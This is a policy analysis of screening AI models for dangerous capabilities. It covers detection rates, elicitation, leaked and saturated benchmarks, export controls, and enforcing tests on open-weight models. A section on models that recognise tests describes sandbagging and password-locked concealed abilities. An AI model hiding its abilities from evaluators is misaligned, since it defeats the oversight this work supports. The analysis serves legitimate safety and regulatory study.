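Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. The number that goes to full testing is

0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 190 = 18.5

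so evaluators run 18 or 19 full tests instead of 200. About half of those tests turn out to be needless, and one dangerous model gets through. If each test takes 22 days, as with GLM-5.2, one team could do the work in a little over a year.

Suppose weak elicitation cuts detection to 60%. The screen then misses four dangerous models instead of one, but the number of full tests falls to 15 or 16. The regulator may see this as progress because the queue is shorter and fewer developers complain.

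| Screen | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 1 | 18 or 19 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 6 | 4 | 15 or 16 |
| Lower pass mark: catches 98%, wrongly flags 20% | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 48 |
| Two separate 60% screens, either of which can flag a model | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 | 27 |

Lowering the pass mark catches nearly all the models it should, but needs almost three teams. Two mediocre screens do nearly as well as one good one, but require eight or nine more full tests. This assumes the two screens miss different models. If both give the model the same poor set of tools, they will tend to miss the same ones.

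The regulator could check the screen by fully testing a random sample of the cleared models. If four of about 184 cleared models were dangerous, a sample of 20 would include at least one dangerous model only 37% of the time, and testing the sample would more than double the workload. Sampling models that scored just below the pass mark would probably work better, but it wouldn't catch a model that scored far too low because the testers failed to elicit what it could do.

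These figures are invented and based on the assumption that the full test is always right. The drop in detection is realistic, though, and has several causes.

### Weak elicitation

Google says in its framework that evaluations should be conservative because other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. Microsoft wants its evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of a realistic attacker.

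The choice of tasks can determine whether a model must be tested. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results on two sets of hacking challenges. On one, Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing. On the harder set, FrontierCyber, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. A threshold of one verified solution on FrontierCyber would have exempted K3 from testing, although UK AISI and CAISI had seen it complete a simulated attack on a company network.

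A tester's access matters as much as effort. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra come from a version with fuller access, which the company plans to offer to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's own set of attempted jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a tester with an ordinary account would mostly be measuring refusals.

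### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on the model doing its best, or at least behaving as it would in use. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among the problems for which the company still needs better evaluations. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though not as well as people could. This doesn't show that a model will act on the difference, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, particularly for the most capable models.

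Fine-tuning may offer a partial remedy. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task often restored the ability without the password. The researchers had built the concealment themselves, so concealment that arose in some other way might be harder to remove. Evaluators with the model's weights can try this method, but they need someone who can already do the task well enough to write the examples.

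### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, a model may have learned them in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to develop attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried about this kind of contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

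Leaked test questions can push scores up and cause needless tests. Under a relative threshold, they can also let dangerous models go untested. If the reference model has memorised the answers, its score is too high, and an equally capable new model that wasn't trained on them falls below the threshold. A developer can also use leaked questions to train a model to answer them wrongly.

Fresh questions avoid the leak but tend to be few, so chance can affect the result. A model that would succeed, in the long run, on half of all flaws like those 20 has about a one-in-four chance of exploiting eight or fewer of them, and so of falling below a threshold of nine. That is a good reason to use several tests together, as OpenAI did, and to repeat the attempts.

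### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought that HumanEval, one of their four benchmarks, might already be saturated. Microsoft is stricter and screens only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%.

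Such limits go out of date quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Under Microsoft's rule, that test would have gone from suitable to unsuitable in three months. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing benchmarks and thresholds every six months, which may still be too slow, even though it is fast for a regulator.

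At first, an outdated screening benchmark mostly causes needless tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which runs on a laptop, scored about 70% on MMLU-Pro in 2025, enough to get past the first step of the EU proposal. If the regulator responds by raising the pass mark to 95%, small differences in prompting will start to determine which models are covered, and some dangerous models will score just below the mark.

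### Gains after the test

People keep improving a model after its release by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they studied raised benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Companies deal with this by testing again. Microsoft repeats its screen at least every six months, and Google runs lighter checks on later versions to see whether a full assessment is due. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes update a model without giving outside testers early access to the new version, so the published assessment may describe a model nobody uses any more.

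Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, to flag a model that might reach that level before its next assessment. If *v* is the dangerous score and *g* is the gain to expect before the next test, the alert belongs at

*v* − *g*

If a score of 50% is dangerous and the expected gain, *g*, is 15 points in six months, evaluators should act at 35%. For a closed model, *g* has to cover only improvements made before the next test, because the developer can restrict the model if that test goes badly. A developer that publishes the weights can't undo the release, so *g* has to include every improvement anyone will make for as long as the model is worth using. Nobody can estimate that well, and this uncertainty is a stronger argument for a lower threshold for open models than any single test result.

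### The dispute over secret benchmarks

Secrecy is one defence against leaks and deliberate failure, because a developer can't train a model to pass or fail on questions the developer has never seen. The American order on hacking made the benchmark classified. A good hacking test may also contain unpatched software flaws, which a government shouldn't publish.

Companies have a stronger incentive to fail tests of dangerous skills than tests of ordinary ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage cheating on their benchmarks, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That works for mathematics, but no company loses customers because its model is bad at making nerve agents, so a low score on that test doesn't hurt its reputation.

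The objections come mostly from lawyers. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and leaves the classified process to settle the meaning. Developers will receive results only "as appropriate", with no deadline for an answer. Because they can see neither the standard nor the evidence, they have little chance of contesting a decision.

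These objections matter more if testing becomes compulsory, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme it disagrees with, but it needs to know whether a legal duty applies to it. Outsiders also have an interest, because only the officials who run the secret benchmark could notice if it became saturated or rewarded the wrong skill.

Developers can also gradually work out a secret pass mark. The order lets them ask whether a model still in development is covered, and each answer reveals something about the mark. If a developer's own tests closely track the government's, four well-chosen questions could narrow the mark to a range of about six points on a 100-point scale.

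A regulator could publish a description of the dangerous ability, the level that counts and a few retired tasks while keeping the live tasks secret, much as exam boards publish the syllabus and some old papers but not the next paper. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest something close to this, with public benchmarks that developers can run themselves and hidden test sets for catching overfitting or deliberate failure. A developer that disputed its result could ask for a second test by different evaluators with security clearance. None of this would expose the live tasks, so it's hard to see what the government gains by classifying the definition too.

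### Developers that refuse

A cooperative developer can run the screen itself, with the regulator checking some of the results. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the regulator gets substantially better performance using the developer's stated methods, the regulator's figure should count. The American order has no provision for a developer that refuses to cooperate. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the president could still demand information, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry.

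A regulator that can't compel access to a closed model can only buy an ordinary account. It has to wait until the service opens, it can't turn off the safeguards, and the developer can close the account. Each of these limits lowers the measured score. A law could treat every developer's refusal to give access as a failed screen, which would give a developer with a harmless model a reason to take part. This would have less effect on a company with no business in the country.

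A regulator can test a model with published weights without anyone's consent. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the company released it. Evaluators with the weights can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and run it as often as they can afford. The regulator may therefore measure an open model from an unfriendly developer more accurately than a closed one.

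The capability measurement comes too late to stop the release, as happened with GLM-5.2. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its deployment.

A late result can still trigger a test of the developer's next model. If GLM-5.2's hacking skill had exceeded the legal threshold, the law could have presumed that Zhipu's next large model would exceed it too, and required a test before release. The regulator would then have known by 8 July which developer to approach, without having seen the new model.

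## What export controls show about lists and thresholds

Since October 2022 the United States has used a list of countries combined with performance limits to decide which AI chips can be exported to China. No government has applied such a rule to AI models for as long, so the chip controls are the best record of how companies respond to one.

Export controls are an imperfect comparison because they govern what leaves a country, while a testing rule also has to govern what enters it. To keep a chip out of China, the Commerce Department can put pressure on Nvidia, an American company with a lot to lose. It has no similar company to pressure when it wants to test a model from Beijing, because the developer and the weights are abroad from the start. The department's rules on incoming technology, such as the Kaspersky ban, are a closer precedent for that. Evasion also has different effects, since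 a chip that Nvidia has slowed down to stay within a limit is at least slower, but keeping a model just below a compute threshold hardly makes it safer.

### Chips designed to fit the limit

Commerce's first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that reached two figures at once: a processing performance of 4,800, and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Processing performance, which Commerce now calls total processing performance or TPP, is

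TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits in each number)

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

About a month later, Nvidia had a replacement for Chinese customers, the A800. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Slow links hinder training one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can partly make up for this. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s.

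Commerce took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on link speed and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density was meant to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The new restrictions applied to a data-centre chip with any of these:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
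- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fell below the second condition's TPP threshold by 32 points, or 1.3%. Its memory was also faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters because a chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching the model's weights. As developers turned to models that reason at length before answering, the H20 became more valuable, though its TPP hadn't changed. Pre-training compute became much less useful as a measure in the same way.

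In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July. In January 2026 it went much further and agreed to consider sales to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within those limits, although its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The official in charge of export controls then pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

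Nvidia twice responded to a fixed limit by legally designing a chip just below it. A legislature that writes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into a testing law should expect AI developers to do the same, and more easily, since they only have to stop training a little early rather than design a different chip. The density rule made one workaround harder, so a second measure can help. The April letter, which covered any chip comparable to the H20, was harder to design around, but it gave Nvidia no warning.

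### Smuggled chips

Other suppliers broke the rules. CNAS, a security think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Both figures are uncertain, as CNAS's wide range suggests, because the people involved try to hide the trade.

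Prosecutors have firmer evidence about how chips are smuggled. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In a Florida case from November 2025, the defendants allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never sold any real estate. A Texas businessman pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in that scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from a made-up company, Sandkyan.

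### Megaspeed

The biggest investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It reportedly acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). According to the official timeline in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and American agents inspected the company in person. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

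Reuters then obtained internal records listing $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, some of them with a subsidiary of Alibaba (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) converts the total to Singapore dollars). The records include customer deposits and loans as well as orders, which probably explains why the total is so much larger than Megaspeed's purchases. In one entry, the subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, ordered 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips for $1.52 billion. But the records don't identify who used the computers or establish that any hardware went to China, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026).

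The case was still open in early December 2026. The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex in late November, and Alibaba replied that Apex had never broken American export rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent hardware on to other countries.

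Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). However, he no longer denies that smuggling happens. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but he would not stand by that remark when two committees questioned him (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). The attorney general says prosecutors have found no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia (Kagi News, *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe*, 2026).

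### Renting what a company can't buy

If Megaspeed's chips stayed in South-East Asia, much of its business may have been legal. Commerce already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. But it had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy there without a licence.

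Commerce closed most of that gap on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

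The data-centre rule combines a nationality test with a technical threshold, applying only to a large amount of computing for a company from a listed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At the rate used in the Commission's hardware method, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a Chinese developer that stayed within the limit at one site could hardly train a leading model there.

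A Chinese customer could stay under the limit by renting from several sites, because the limit covers a group of data centres only if they are "linked", meaning that they work as one through a network. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That is ordinary legal advice, but it is also the first step towards designing a business around the limit. Training one model across unconnected sites is slow, but answering users' questions and generating text to train another model are easy to divide between sites.

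Commerce also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which pick products or videos for people. Someone will have to check whether a cluster of chips with that label is actually used for recommendations.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration made the one attempt to put export controls on model weights in its last week. Its AI Diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025, divided the world into three tiers. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, while China and the other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including Switzerland and Poland, were each limited to around 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could get more.

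The rule also gave model weights their own entry on the control list. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for trusted recipients. The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, since restricting them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better model.

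Those exclusions made little difference at first. The largest well-documented open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so no known open model reached the threshold. But as open models improved, the rule would have exempted more and more closed models from control. DeepSeek's release policy also uses a baseline that moves as open models improve.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The November 2026 rule deleted it, including the entry for weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that nobody enforced the Diffusion rule, so it provides no evidence about whether an export control on closed weights would work.

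### Why published files are exempt

Export regulations generally don't apply to "published" technology or software, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Requiring a licence for something already on the internet would burden people who follow the law without stopping anyone else. Scientists also need to be able to publish and discuss research without asking permission. Requiring a licence to publish could also be unconstitutional. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that requiring one for encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Whether model weights count as speech is even less settled, because people can't read a list of a trillion numbers the way they can read source code.

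The Diffusion rule exempted published weights, so an American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a powerful closed model to one customer in Beijing, but not to post the same file for the whole world, including that customer.

Encryption is a partial exception. Anyone who publishes source code with non-standard encryption must still tell the government where to find it. This is only a duty to notify, but it is a precedent for attaching a condition to publication.

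A testing law wouldn't have to copy the exemption, since it could apply before the weights become public. But if it required American developers to pass the test before publishing, it would be vulnerable to a challenge like Bernstein's.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

Anyone sending controlled American goods, software or technology to a foreign company or person on the Entity List needs a licence. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, to the list in January 2025, saying the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military.

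The listing restricts what Zhipu can receive but not what it releases. An American can legally download GLM-5.2, change it and build a product on it. It is generally also legal for that American to publish the improved version and for Zhipu to download it, because the file is published. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that NIST has identified Zhipu's newest model as the best open-weight model at hacking so far. After twenty months, the listing had not stopped Zhipu from building that model or others from getting it.

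Lists also work poorly against companies that use other names. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American rules. The design matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company that wasn't on the list. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Commerce added Sophgo to the list in January 2025, after the chips had been delivered.

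The Megaspeed records contain another example. The Chinese server maker Inspur has been on the list since 2023, but Aivres, a California company linked to Inspur, kept selling servers with Nvidia chips. One order in the records, for Nvidia's GB300 hardware, was worth $804 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*).

Commerce tried to deal with this in September 2025 by automatically extending the list to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the extension that November as part of a trade truce with China. Even in force, the extension would have missed a company with hidden owners.

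A testing law that listed developers by name would be even easier to avoid. A chip smuggler needs a warehouse, a shipping agent and a plausible customer, but a listed developer could publish a model through a new company whose only asset was a Hugging Face account. Officials would have to work out the connection before they could require a test. Lists work better on companies that want to stay respectable. Nvidia and TSMC check their customers against the Entity List because a violation could cost them billions, and a large cloud company would probably treat a list of untested models the same way.

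### Evidence that the controls slowed developers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the company's problem and that money never had been. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026 because it was short of computing power. Alibaba's subsidiary paid Megaspeed and other contractors about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in South-East Asia, which suggests it couldn't easily get enough at home.

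HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* summary relays the committee's finding that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted". Some of those may be H800s and H20s, which were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the figure doesn't measure smuggling.

The November rule also seems to be having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This figure measures lost sales, and Chinese developers may replace some of the lost computing with chips inside China.

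It is much harder to say how far the controls have held back the models. UK AISI found that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were catching up with closed ones at hacking while the controls were in force. Without the controls, they might have caught up faster, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into efficient training. Distillation also let developers gain abilities they lacked the chips to develop from scratch.

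The controls have worked best on the scarcest equipment. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines required for the most advanced chips. Each machine is about the size of a bus, and ASML has never sold one to China. Partly as a result, Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, the head of American export controls told Congress that June. Nvidia makes millions. Smugglers evade the controls on Nvidia's chips, which are small and numerous enough to move by the thousand, but each chip still costs tens of thousands of dollars and can be in only one place at a time. Zhipu needed a lot of scarce hardware to train GLM-5.2, but anyone can now copy the model's weights for the price of a hard drive.

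## Enforcing a test on weights anyone can download

Several companies usually handle a model from Beijing before someone in Chicago uses it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores the file, a cloud company rents out chips to run it on, and a business often builds it into a product. A government with no power over the developer can place a legal duty on one of these companies instead.

| Party | Possible duty | Legal power | What it would catch | What would escape |
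|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer abroad | Test before publishing | EU AI Act; no American equivalent | Companies with business to lose in the EU | Companies with none |
| Model library | Refuse or remove untested models | Perhaps the EU's Digital Services Act; a new law in the US | Ordinary downloads | Mirrors, file sharing, Chinese libraries |
| Cloud host | Serve only tested models and identify customers | Perhaps the Commerce Department's technology-transaction rules | Most hosted use | Rented bare machines, foreign hosts, private hardware |
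| Business or agency | Use only tested models | Procurement and sector rules | Products in government, banks and power grids | Attackers |
| Private user | Don't run untested models | A new criminal law | A few people under investigation for something else | Nearly everyone |

### The developer abroad

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes companies that supply a model "for payment or free of charge", and the preamble lists direct download as one way to place a model on the market. So Moonshot probably placed Kimi K3 on the EU market when it posted the weights where Europeans could download them, even if it had no office or paying customer there. The supply has to be part of a commercial activity, which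 might exempt a hobbyist, but a company that uses free weights to advertise a paid service would find it hard to claim that exemption.

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no presence in Europe, so the Act requires a local contact. A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, but the developer is still liable for fines. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why.

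The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from appointing a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The developer of such a model needs neither a safety test nor a representative unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. K3 is probably large enough to need both.

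A developer can also try to exclude Europe. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, although people there can still download the files. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It might then have to evaluate a model whose training data it has never seen.

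### Whether Chinese developers have complied

There is little public evidence on compliance. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025, but signing is optional. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative.

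According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about how they protect their models from theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, and Chinese companies may be in either group. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which covers the Commission's October questions about attacks by AI agents, names only OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, no case under the Act against a Chinese open-weight developer had become public.

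The Commission has the power to bring a case. It can fine a company just for refusing to answer, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also have a model taken off the market, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the unit responsible had 36 people in July, according to Stan, and its penalties would hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba has far more to lose than DeepSeek. It sells to Europeans through AliExpress and runs data centres in Germany, and its revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so a 3% fine could come to $4 billion.

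Privacy regulators have already tried to make DeepSeek obey foreign law. When Italy's authority questioned the company in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered a block on the app. In South Korea, DeepSeek changed its practices and got the app back into the stores in about ten weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) calls this pattern "selective engagement" and attributes the better result in South Korea to the regulator's record of tough enforcement. It also reports that DeepSeek's use worldwide still grew by 960%. These regulators were dealing with an app that collected personal data, and even the Italian block didn't affect copies of the weights.

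### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (about 1%) had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

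This count would not include private tests or many of the tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek, but it has published most of its results without naming the models, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

The count also gives the same weight to a small model from 2021 as to K3. Most of the 857 probably never needed a test for dangerous abilities, so the 3.6% is a poor measure of how many dangerous models went untested. The single case of DeepSeek's V3.2 is more worrying. DeepSeek released it in late 2025 and described it as only slightly behind the best American models, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign of any safety testing before release.

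If libraries had refused every model that lacked a published safety result, they could have posted at most nine of the 857 on launch day. A duty on libraries therefore has to be limited to capable models, or it would mostly block harmless ones.

### Model libraries

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could order it to refuse to host a covered model that has no test result. The nearest precedent is the 2024 law on TikTok, which bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing certain apps controlled by a foreign adversary. The penalty can reach $5,000 for each American user.

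The president would have more trouble doing this alone. The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology rest on an emergency-powers statute that doesn't let the president regulate the import of "informational materials." In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to stop President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would treat weights as informational materials too.

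European regulators have another way to put pressure on a model library such as Hugging Face. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Asia Business Outlook says the commissioner did this because it is hard to enforce the law directly against Chinese companies, and notes that platforms can be fined up to 6% of worldwide revenue. If a developer published a model without the evaluation that the AI Act requires, a regulator might similarly report it to Hugging Face. No court has ruled on whether the missing evaluation would make the model file illegal content.

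Model weights are hard to remove from circulation once people have copies. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted them for file sharing, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop them from circulating. With a file-sharing system such as BitTorrent, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Developers can also use this method deliberately, as France's Mistral did when it released its first model in 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link.

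File size is only a modest obstacle to downloading the weights. If K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which takes a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. An American order to Hugging Face also wouldn't affect ModelScope, Alibaba's own model library.

A library could block exact copies by checksum, but not altered ones. Removing a model would still stop a careful company from using it and make it less convenient for everybody else, but it wouldn't stop an attacker willing to spend an evening looking for another copy.

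### Cloud hosts

Many people use open models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the weights on its own machines. Seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall reports.

The largest models also need a lot of memory. Just holding K3's 1.4 terabytes takes at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that many, but they could rent them for $36 an hour, at $2 per chip. A duty on cloud companies could therefore affect even people who already have the file.

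A host can monitor requests, filter dangerous ones and close accounts, which restores much of the control the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that registration, identity checks and monitoring should increase with a model's capability, with bodies such as national safety institutes setting the tiers. In their highest tier, nobody could download the weights. That restriction would not work for a foreign model that is already public, but the rules for hosted use could still apply.

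The US government's legal power to enforce a test through cloud companies is uncertain. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The department hadn't finalized the rule when President Biden left office. The proposal also focused on training, but a rule aimed at misuse would have to cover people who only run a model.

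Any such rule would have to distinguish between two kinds of cloud service. A company that offers K3 as a ready-made service knows which model it is running. A company that rents out a bare machine may know only that the customer is using 18 chips. To learn more, it would have to inspect the customer's files, which banks and hospitals would strongly oppose. Attackers would move to bare machines or to hosts in other countries.

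Identity checks are also fallible. Anthropic says the companies that distilled Claude used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a criminal needs only one. The checks can shut out legitimate researchers too. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than researchers who work on defence. Those academics now use hosted open models instead, and strict identity checks could make those harder to access as well.

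### Government buyers and critical infrastructure

A government can decide what its own agencies buy even if it has no power over the developer. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the US Department of Homeland Security later did the same for civilian agencies. These bans target DeepSeek by name, but procurement rules can also require a test. Under the American programme FedRAMP, a cloud service generally has to pass a security assessment before federal agencies can use it. Governments could set a similar requirement for models, including those inside other products. Some suppliers would then use tested models for all their customers, because maintaining a separate government version costs money.

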